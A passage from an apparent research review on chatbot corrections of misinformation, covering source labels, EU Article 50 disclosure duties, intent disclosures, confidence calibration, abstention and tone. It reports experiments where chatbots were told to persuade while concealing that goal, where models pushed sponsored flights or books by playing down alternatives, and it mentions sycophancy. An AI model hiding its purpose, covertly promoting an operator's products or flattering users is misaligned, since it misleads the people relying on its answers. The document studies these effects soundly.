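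Xu and colleagues showed 543 people in China a false warning against flu vaccination in pregnancy, followed by a correction. Participants believed the correction more when it carried the name and logo of the National Health Commission than when it came from the chatbot DeepSeek or an unnamed source, at least partly because they saw the commission as more credible.

Expertise can't explain the results of Ballot and colleagues, though, because a communication student isn't an authority on COVID-19. Either being human or having an innocent reason to talk must have helped the student.

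An experiment on ethical advice shows more cleanly how much naming the AI lowers people's opinion of its advice, though it didn't test correction. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave 642 people dilemmas that readers had sent to *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. Before seeing any advice, one group chose an AI over a human expert in 27.4% of cases. Another group read GPT-4's advice next to the columnist's, with both sources named, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. A third group, who weren't told the sources, found the AI's more useful in 53.7% of cases.

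Naming the AI therefore made people choose it about 7 percentage points less often. Reading the advice seems to have raised that rate by 19 points, but part of the increase may come from a change in the question. The first group said whom they would rather hear from, while the others judged which piece of advice was more useful.

### A human label can make bad arguments look better

All of this measures how often people accept a message. If human labels helped people accept good arguments in particular, that would count in their favour, but the best evidence suggests the reverse.

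Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw one label throughout, or none. Sound comments scored about 3.8 on average, with similar ratings under every label. The flawed ones did not:

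| Label on the comments | Average rating of flawed comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by an AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by an AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

People rated sound comments about 1.3 points above flawed ones under the AI label, but only about half a point above them under the human label. People who saw either of the labels that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked less carefully, yet they were just as confident in their ratings. The comments were written by humans with AI assistance, so one of the two labels that made people least critical was true.

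Corrections can also contain fallacies. If labeling the speaker as human increases acceptance mainly by leading people to overlook bad reasoning, it will increase over-reliance without making people more likely to accept correct corrections. Nahar and colleagues measured ratings of short comments in which fallacies were unusually common, so the size of the effect may be different in a debunking dialogue.

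An AI label doesn't reliably protect people from false content. According to *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, misleading information about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the researchers credited it to a human or an AI.

### Explaining the conflicting results

Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues partly because health matters more to people personally. Other health studies are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues found that a health authority was more effective than a chatbot, and a review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes research where an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. But none of these experiments compared health beliefs with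 other beliefs under the same procedure. Ballot and colleagues also chose people who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine, so their study may have been unusual in its participants as well as its topic.

They also suggest that the public has become warier of AI after disappointing experiences with chatbots and bad press. This is possible, and Gallegos and colleagues warn that their result, based on data from 2024, could become outdated. They also found that older people reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one, so feelings about AI can matter. However, nobody has run the same label experiment twice, a year or two apart. The review by Zehnle and colleagues found that resistance to AI was falling in work published up to 2023, so any increase in wariness would have to be a recent reversal.

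Differences in design could explain much of the conflict, even if the public has not changed. Boissin and colleagues used a vague human label and kept participants who did not believe it, which would hide a real effect. Ballot and colleagues used an elaborate human label and removed participants who did not believe it, which would exaggerate the effect. A human advantage of about 3 points among people who believe the label would fit both studies, and Gallegos and colleagues could not rule out an advantage of that size.

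On that reading, an honest label makes a correction less persuasive, but by much less than the evidence in the message makes it more persuasive. Even in the least favourable of the debunking experiments, the conversation labeled as AI lowered belief by 7.9 points more than the control conversation did.

### The duty to disclose in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, or to some law enforcement systems.

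The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these words, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. One prominent notice is usually enough, but systems that give health or financial advice will probably need to repeat it. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" or mentioning that it is an AI only in the terms and conditions does not meet the requirement.

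The Commission reads the exception for obvious cases as covering only situations where there is almost no doubt that the speaker is an AI. A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot on a public help desk does not. An AI critic for programmers may therefore not need a notice.

The duty to disclose falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. This might seem to let a clinic buy a properly labeled chatbot and rename it "Dr Anna", but there are several obstacles:

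- A clinic that builds its own chatbot, or modifies someone else's and puts it into service under its own name, becomes a provider and takes on the duty itself.
- The original provider must ensure that the system keeps informing people whoever deploys it, so the clinic would be defeating a notice that the law requires.
- EU consumer law separately prohibits businesses from misleading people about the main characteristics of a service.

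According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The rules also apply to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output.

Researchers can still run experiments with false labels, because the Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Their studies remain subject to research ethics and data protection rules. A company testing a chatbot with a human persona on its customers could not rely on that exclusion, because the chatbot would also be serving them.

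A false human label would be dishonest even where no such law applied. People use the label to judge how much to trust claims they can't check, so a false one gets them to accept a correction by misinforming them about the speaker. The deception is also hard to keep up, since nearly a third of the people Ballot and colleagues tried to deceive had doubts, despite the office hours and the spelling mistakes. Goel warns that if trust in AI declines, people will have more incentive to put human labels on AI-written messages.

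### What a designer can still choose

Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might let people engage with AI advice before learning that it came from an AI. A public chatbot in the EU can't do this, because it has to tell people that they are talking to an AI by the first interaction. The designer can still decide what else the notice contains. For the Moon sceptic, it could read: "You are talking to an AI system. It can make mistakes, so each claim links to a source you can open." The links let the reader check the claims and depend less on the AI label.

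If people contributed to the work, the designer can describe what they did, but the wording needs care. Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas that a human had refined. "Human with AI assistance" would therefore be the wrong label for a chatbot's answer that a pharmacist spent ten seconds approving.

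A chatbot can also cite an authority without posing as one. To correct the false warning about flu vaccination, it could quote the health agency's advice and link to it. Xu and colleagues also found that, whatever the label, people believed the correction more when it acknowledged common worries about the vaccine and then answered them than when it gave only the evidence for safety. They tested only a true correction, so a designer should check that this format doesn't make false ones more convincing.

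If having a human speaker is worth the cost, a person can take over from the AI. Under the Commission's guidelines, the chatbot duty does not cover AI-drafted replies if a person properly reviews and sends them as the main point of contact. For example, a nurse could review an AI's draft reply to a worried patient, correct it where necessary, and sign and send it. The duty would still apply if a nurse merely might step in.

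## Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

Article 50 requires the provider of a chatbot to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not what the operator has instructed it to achieve. An intent disclosure states that goal as well. For the Moon sceptic, it might read: "We have told this chatbot to persuade you that the landings happened."

In the first section's formula, reading such a disclosure should raise *m*, the chance that the AI would deny the claim whether or not it was true. People who see no disclosure may still suppose that the AI is there to change their mind, favours a rival political group, or makes money for the company that runs it. Researchers have tested warnings about all three motives, though more often with political opinions and purchases than with false beliefs.

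### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found people fairly easy to persuade, and reused the most effective instructions from that work. The chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had to win support for the policy with facts and expert opinion, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The survey presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

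One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and an explanation that they would be talking to a chatbot, not a person. Banners above and below the chat repeated this. A third group saw the same card with an added highlighted box, which warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and gave the position it would argue for. Below the box, people could read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order not to disclose its goal. The chatbot's server received no information about which card a person had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it.

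Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI notice and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies. The AI notice made little difference, and the data rule out an effect of much more than 2 points in either direction.

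Only 79% of the people who saw the intent disclosure recalled it correctly afterward. If the disclosure affected only the people who recalled it correctly, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points.

### Arguing back without getting angry

People who had seen the instructions scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge than people who had seen only the AI notice. They also reported more counterarguing, by 0.49 points. The transcripts support this, as 15.5% of the people who saw the instructions openly disagreed at least once, with phrases such as "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the notice.

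They rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative and the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but they were not significantly angrier. Reactance normally involves some anger, so their response looks more like extra scrutiny than reactance. The researchers asked about these reactions after measuring attitudes, so the results can't show that the scrutiny caused the smaller shift.

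The disclosure also made people rate the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale, and raised support for penalties against organisations that use them by 0.35 points. The AI notice alone had no such effect. These changes are modest, and the average acceptability rating was still about 4.5, above the midpoint. But everyone had to complete two rounds of conversation, so the experiment can't show how many people would have ignored the campaign after reading the card.

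### A general warning can work too

People may become more guarded even if they don't know a particular chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI.

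In the Grok experiment, some people read a general warning, and others read a version that also named the side the AI had instructions to argue. The general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 3.2 points and the version naming the side by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may soon work out which side the AI is on from a one-sided conversation.

Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% (37% to 60%). The size of the effect is probably less certain than that range suggests. When they pooled the results in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, which is about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. The two methods weight the topics differently, and neither is obviously right for predicting the effect on a new topic.

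The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI in general. The estimated loss was 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and a loss of more than 2.4 points would fit the data poorly.

### Announcing the goal to people who believe a conspiracy theory

When Costello and colleagues told believers in a conspiracy theory that the AI would try to talk them out of it, the conversation still reduced their belief. They estimated that the announcement weakened this effect by 1.8 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. Belief fell 10.9 points in the ordinary conversation, so the range includes a halving of the effect (about 5.5 points), but the researchers put the probability that at least half the effect survived at 97% or more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's interval includes a cut as small as 35%, so the two results could reflect the same underlying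 effect.

Participants in the version presented as a debate also knew the AI's aim, because they read that they and the AI would each try to persuade the other. Their belief fell 11.9 points. If the two announcements work in the same way, their results can be averaged. On a rough calculation, disclosure then made the drop in belief 0.6 points smaller on average, with a range from about 4 points smaller to about 3 points larger. That would rule out a halving of the drop, which suggests that disclosing intent mattered less for conspiracy beliefs than for policies.

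The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

- In the policy experiment, the chatbot spoke for a campaign, which has an obvious interest in winning support. In the conspiracy experiment, the stated purpose was to see how people and AI discuss complicated topics.
- Only the policy participants learned that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal, which is a reason to doubt its honesty as well as its neutrality.
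- The conspiracy participants read one added sentence about persuasion, and the same instructions still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental". The policy participants had a reminder on screen throughout.
- Support for a policy depends partly on values, and there are usually reasonable arguments on both sides. A persuader can leave out the other side's best points. There is much less to leave out about whether a rod held up the Apollo flag.

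Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked without mentioning a campaign or an order to conceal, so neither seems necessary. The wording and the subject are more likely explanations, but none of these experiments varied them separately. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

### Suspecting that the AI favours the other party

A person can accept that an AI is trying to inform them and still think it favors the other political side. President Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. People also ask chatbots to settle political disputes in public. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes Grok and Perplexity accounts on X that reply to users who mention them.

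*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether suspecting an AI of political bias weakens its corrections. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans each talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The model was instructed not to deceive, and it argued for the view of most academic economists over three rounds of conversation.

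Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources favoured by the opposing party. Others read a stronger version that added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump. The photographs and the facts about Altman were real, but the researchers chose which ones each person saw.

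Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning, which is 23% less (9% to 35%), and by 0.86 points after the stronger one, which is 28% less (16% to 40%). Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

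Another group read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities. Both partisan warnings weakened the correction significantly more than this general warning did. Admitting that an AI is fallible therefore seems to weaken its corrections less than giving people a reason to think it is against them.

DiGiuseppe and Robison used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts. People who had read the stronger warning wrote and argued more, and showed little sign of dismissing the AI or giving up on the conversation. In that respect they resembled the people who read the campaign chatbot's instructions. Their trust in AI chatbots also fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and their willingness to have an AI challenge their opinions again fell by 0.20.

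A partisan motive should not make every correction less credible. Suppose a Republican who favours rent control thinks ChatGPT leans left. He would expect a left-leaning source to support rent control, so he should find its criticism of the policy more credible, as in Young and de‐Wit's model of sources that speak against their own side. Yet the warnings still weakened corrections when DiGiuseppe and Robison took into account whether the misconception fitted the person's party. People seem to have become warier of the AI in general, without working out what its supposed bias would lead it to say.

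The suspicion also had little to do with what the operator was doing. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue for the economists' view, whichever party that view favored, and the warnings left this out. An operator could tell people whose view the AI is defending and why, which might reduce the suspicion, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Suspecting that the AI serves its owner

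People have good reason to be suspicious of an AI's commercial motives. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently encouraged them to. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65% called advertising in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called it acceptable. That gap is wide, though the survey is too small to show much about public opinion.

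Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether a warning protects people from a chatbot's persuasion. They randomly designated a fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people who read e-books choose a book. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When the researchers instructed it to promote them, 61.2% did. When they also told people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one.

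The difference of 5.7 percentage points between the last two groups was not statistically significant. The groups also came from separate experiments run a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable. Based on the reported standard errors, the warning could plausibly have reduced the effect of promotion by as much as 12.5 points, which is little more than a third of the 34.4 points that promotion had added.

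Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels without realising that the chatbot's descriptions were part of the promotion. This is plausible because people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had been lukewarm about the others or added warnings about them. A label on the sponsored book doesn't show that the chatbot is playing down the others.

A chatbot that helps a reader choose a novel isn't contradicting anything the reader believes, so it isn't correcting them. The closest case for a designer would be a pharmacy's chatbot telling a customer that cheap ibuprofen doesn't work as well as the branded kind. The customer has good reason to discount that, since the pharmacy earns more if they believe it. If the chatbot instead told them the cheap kind was just as good, a profit motive couldn't explain the advice, and they should discount it much less.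 An experiment could compare the two corrections with and without disclosing how the pharmacy makes its money.

### What honesty costs

Disclosing an AI's intent can weaken accurate messages, which makes it harder to recommend. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked 12,681 claims from their chatbot with an automated procedure, which rated 95.7% of them accurate. Most of the persuasion that their disclosure prevented had therefore relied on true statements. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings also weakened corrections that most academic economists would endorse.

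A disclosure that reduces people's acceptance of right and wrong corrections by the same proportion can do good or harm, depending on the AI. In a hypothetical case, people accept 60% of an AI's right corrections and 40% of its wrong ones, and a disclosure halves these rates to 30% and 20%.

| Disagreements in which the AI is right | Disclosure | Answers fixed | Answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
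| 90 of 100 | No | 54 | 4 | +50 |
| 90 of 100 | Yes | 27 | 2 | +25 |
| 30 of 100 | No | 18 | 28 | −10 |
| 30 of 100 | Yes | 9 | 14 | −5 |

The disclosure leaves people with 25 fewer right answers when the AI is accurate and 5 more when it is inaccurate. A better disclosure would have to make people reject more of the wrong corrections without rejecting as many of the right ones. The experiments on intent can't show whether any wording does that, because none of them compared right corrections with wrong ones.

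### Why disclose anyway

True statements can still mislead, as the chatbot's choice of examples did in the first section's number puzzle. A campaign's chatbot chooses its facts to favour one policy. People who know this have good reason to change their views less than they would after hearing a neutral account of the same facts, so some of the drop in persuasion in the policy experiment may have been justified.

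Hiding a chatbot's purpose is also wrong even if everything it writes is true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on philosophical work that holds that covert influence is wrong because its purpose is hidden. A person who knows that a chatbot has been instructed to change their mind can decide whether to talk to it at all. A health agency that hides those instructions because people would otherwise resist takes that decision away from them.

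People may find out what an AI was trying to do even if it doesn't tell them. After choosing a book, participants in Salvi and colleagues' study could keep it or take a dollar instead. Once they learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, and by about 1 point among people who had used a search engine. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start, which weakens the support this result gives for disclosure. A notice that people don't connect with the chatbot's behavior won't prevent them from feeling misled later.

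Disclosure also leaves much of the persuasive effect intact. The campaign chatbot still moved people by 6.3 points after they had read its instructions, and corrections of economic misconceptions kept about three quarters of their effect when people saw the stronger partisan warning. Operators who disclose lose some persuasive effect, but the people they do persuade know what the AI was trying to do.

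For political campaigns, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest building on an EU regulation that requires political advertisements to be labeled and to name their sponsors. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but lawmakers could similarly require the operator of a persuasive chatbot to disclose the chatbot's goal and instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that such disclosures would need to be binding and open to audit, because an operator could misreport what it had told the AI to do. People may also stop noticing the disclosures after seeing enough of them.

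### Choosing the words

Researchers have tested quite different wordings, on different topics and with different models, so the figures below are not a ranking:

| What people read before the conversation | Study | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| They would be talking to an AI chatbot, not a person | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No detectable change |
| The same, plus the chatbot's goal, method and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Cut by 54% |
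| Language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | Cut by 46% (in percentage terms) |
| The AI would try to persuade them that their belief was untrue, but was neutral | Costello and colleagues | Cut by 16%, perhaps by nothing |
| ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Cut by 23% |
| The same, plus the chief executive's political links | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Cut by 28% |
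| The chatbot would promote some products, which carried labels | Salvi and colleagues | No significant change |

The longer notices combine the goal, the method and the order to conceal it, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which of these people reacted to. An operator can easily choose not to give the order, and the chatbot can then answer truthfully when someone asks what it is trying to do.

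None of these notices explained how the operator had chosen which side the AI would argue, which is what a careful reader most needs to know. Suppose the Moon sceptic is 80% sure the landings were a hoax. If the operator tells its chatbot to argue against whatever people believe, the chatbot's denial carries no information, and only its evidence should affect the sceptic's confidence. But suppose the operator has experts check each claim first, and tells the chatbot to argue against a claim only if they judge it false. The chatbot still has orders to persuade, but they now depend on what the experts find. If the experts are right 90% of the time, the denial alone should lower the sceptic's confidence to 31%, the same answer the formula from the first section gives for an impartial AI with that accuracy.

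The notice for the sceptic could therefore read: "This chatbot will try to persuade you that the Moon landings happened. We gave it that task after historians reviewed the evidence. You can read their review here." An operator can honestly write this only if the review took place and could have come out the other way. A dishonest operator could copy the wording, so the notice should link to a review that readers can check. The wording is untested, and a trial should show it with both accurate and mistaken corrections, because mentioning experts could also make people too ready to accept the mistakes.

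## Setting how certain and how friendly the AI sounds

Every correction gives some impression of how sure the AI is, even if the designer didn't plan it. "The landings happened" sounds more certain than "I think the landings probably happened." That impression helps the reader only if it matches how often the AI is right.

### What calibration means

An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. If only 60% of them are right, the AI is overconfident, and if 95% are right, it is underconfident.

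If an AI's confidence is calibrated, the reader can use it as *r*, the AI's accuracy in the first section's formula, for that particular answer. If the AI sounds 90% sure when it denies a claim the reader is 80% sure of, a reader who trusts that confidence would drop to 31%. But if the AI is right only 60% of the time when it sounds that sure, the reader should drop only to 73%.

To be useful, an AI's stated confidence needs to be calibrated and also higher on right answers than on wrong ones. An AI that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the figure to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

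### What readers take confidence to mean

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they understood "85% confident" in several ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she would have no reason to check it herself. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

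Expressing confidence in words is no clearer, because people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. If one reader takes "fairly sure" to mean 90% and another takes it to mean 60%, the same correction should shift the first reader's belief much more.

The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. Most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a cautious sentence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. That is a small gap for such different signals, and the researchers found no evidence that its size depended on the format. The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers was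 about the same.

People then learned whether the answer was right. Their trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell further when the chatbot had shown high confidence (0.57 points) than when it had shown low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that designers may therefore do better to understate confidence. But people who saw high confidence generally began with more trust, so their trust had further to fall. Understating confidence will also lead readers to give too little weight to corrections that are right.

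### From "I'm not sure, but" to highlighted words

Research on how chatbots should express doubt often starts from a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people answered medical questions with an AI's help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when it began its answers with "I'm not sure, but", and that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" was less effective. Participants could also search the web, and those who did were more accurate. But *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) notes that people with the AI were less accurate overall than people without it.

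An opening phrase applies to the whole answer, though an AI may be sure of one claim and unsure of the next. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an AI's answer that they could accept or reject. Half of the answers were wrong. People could open the AI's links or search the web before deciding.

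A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty. Another quarter saw one number for the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning with a number for each step, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Final answers right |
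|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One figure for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| A figure for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Highlighting words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people showed no sign of getting better at spotting errors. The other two formats didn't raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. None of the formats significantly changed accuracy.

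The step-by-step diagram also reduced checking. People opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The researchers suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. If so, people judged answers no more accurately with the diagram than they did by checking.

Part of the problem with highlighted words may be what the color measures. The researchers took the probability that the language model had given each piece of a word, averaged the logarithms of these probabilities, and calculated

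$$\text{uncertainty of a word} = 1 - e^{\text{average log probability}}$$

If a word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, its uncertainty is 26%. But if a model gives "big" and "large" a probability of one half each, the word it picks will look 50% uncertain even though the fact is not in doubt. A model can also assign a high probability to every digit of a false drug dose.

The experiment has two limits as a test of format. The researchers calculated uncertainty differently at each level of detail, so the numbers changed along with the display. They also didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of real models. A display can't help people find errors if its numbers don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

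### Withholding advice

An AI can also withhold advice when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. In principle, this spares people the worst corrections. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how abstention affects people's response to the advice they still receive.

The researchers analysed data from 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. People chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI always gave advice. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the decisions they saw the message "No advice available." The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, where everyone received the same kind of advice.

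The AI withheld advice at random, regardless of its confidence, and all of its advice was sound. The experiment therefore isolates how people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice, without the benefit of filtering out bad advice.

The 115 people who rated their financial skills highest accepted the advice in 53.3% of responses if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Everyone else accepted it in 68.1% of responses if the AI had sometimes abstained and 73.4% if it had always advised. The difference between the two groups of people was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016), but the drop among those who rated their skills lower could be due to chance.

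Withholding advice on some decisions seems to have kept self-rated experts from starting to ignore the AI. Before the AI first abstained, those whose initial choice was wrong accepted its advice at similar rates in the two groups (60.6% with abstention and 56.7% without). Afterward, acceptance was 67.2% with abstention but only 41.4% among those who kept receiving advice on every decision. People's response to abstention depended on how expert they felt, and the accuracy of their initial choices didn't predict it.

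Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of weighing one recommendation after another. Self-rated experts did report about 20% less effort when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15.

A company whose users think of themselves as experts therefore has another reason to make its AI selective, besides avoiding errors. If its users feel less sure of themselves, the company should test whether the AI's silence makes them less attentive to it. In either case, the AI should show when it is abstaining, because a programmer may take an AI critic's silence about a doubtful line of code as approval.

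### How sure people are of themselves

In many products, people see an AI's view only if they ask for it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and let them request suggestions from an AI. They requested suggestions for 81% of events, but were less likely to if they were confident in their own planning, and more likely to if they were confident in the AI. Those who were confident in themselves also copied less of the advice they requested.

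The pattern matters for corrections, even though planning a camping trip differs from being told one is wrong. People who are confidently mistaken have the most to gain from a correction but are the least likely to ask for one. Where mistakes can cause serious harm, as with drug doses, a designer can't rely on users to press a button when in doubt.

The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who declined the advice included that step in 30% of their plans, compared with 15% for people who requested the advice. Since people chose whether to see the advice, the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 300 people to plan with or without the advice, and removed three steps from each of the AI's plans. People without the advice included 24.7% of the missing steps, and people with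 it included 17.9%.

Overall, plans made with the advice still covered more of the steps in a model answer than plans made without it (55.5% compared with 43.5%). But people also became more confident in the AI after seeing its incomplete plans, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised people's confidence in themselves as well. The evidence for that is weaker, because among people with average confidence at the start, those who received advice ended up no more confident in themselves than those who didn't. A designer shouldn't take users' rising confidence in an AI as evidence that they have checked its work.

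### A conversational tone

Tone can make an answer more believable without adding evidence. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt and received false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. People trusted the more conversational version more. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that this was true even for absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

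Liao and Sundar explain this with what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A conversational style makes that assumption less likely to come to mind. Unlike the machine heuristic in the first section, this assumption lowers trust in machines.

The experiment also compared ways of encouraging people to check the answer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second had to click a button to check the answer before going on, a third could click the button or ignore it, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. The false information became less credible only to people who clicked the button, so the warning icon wasn't enough by itself. Nearly half of those who could ignore the button clicked it.

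People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so the optional button may look more effective than it is. Because the assistant gave everyone false information, the experiment also can't show whether the button would have made people more willing to believe a true answer, as a good checking tool should.

Yazan and colleagues tested a warm tone on both right and wrong answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time. A warm chatbot and a neutral one gave the same answers, but the warm one began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to continue.

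Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (*p* = 0.030), which the paper presents as over-reliance caused by warmth. But the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong, as considerate wording did in the experiment by Mizrak and colleagues.

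The AI's warmth made no detectable difference to whether people looked things up, which depended mostly on the person. 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Because some readers will never follow a link under a correction, the correction itself should contain the most important evidence.

### An AI that agrees too much

A friendly AI can still tell people they are wrong. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is separate from friendliness, though developers often produce both with the same instructions.

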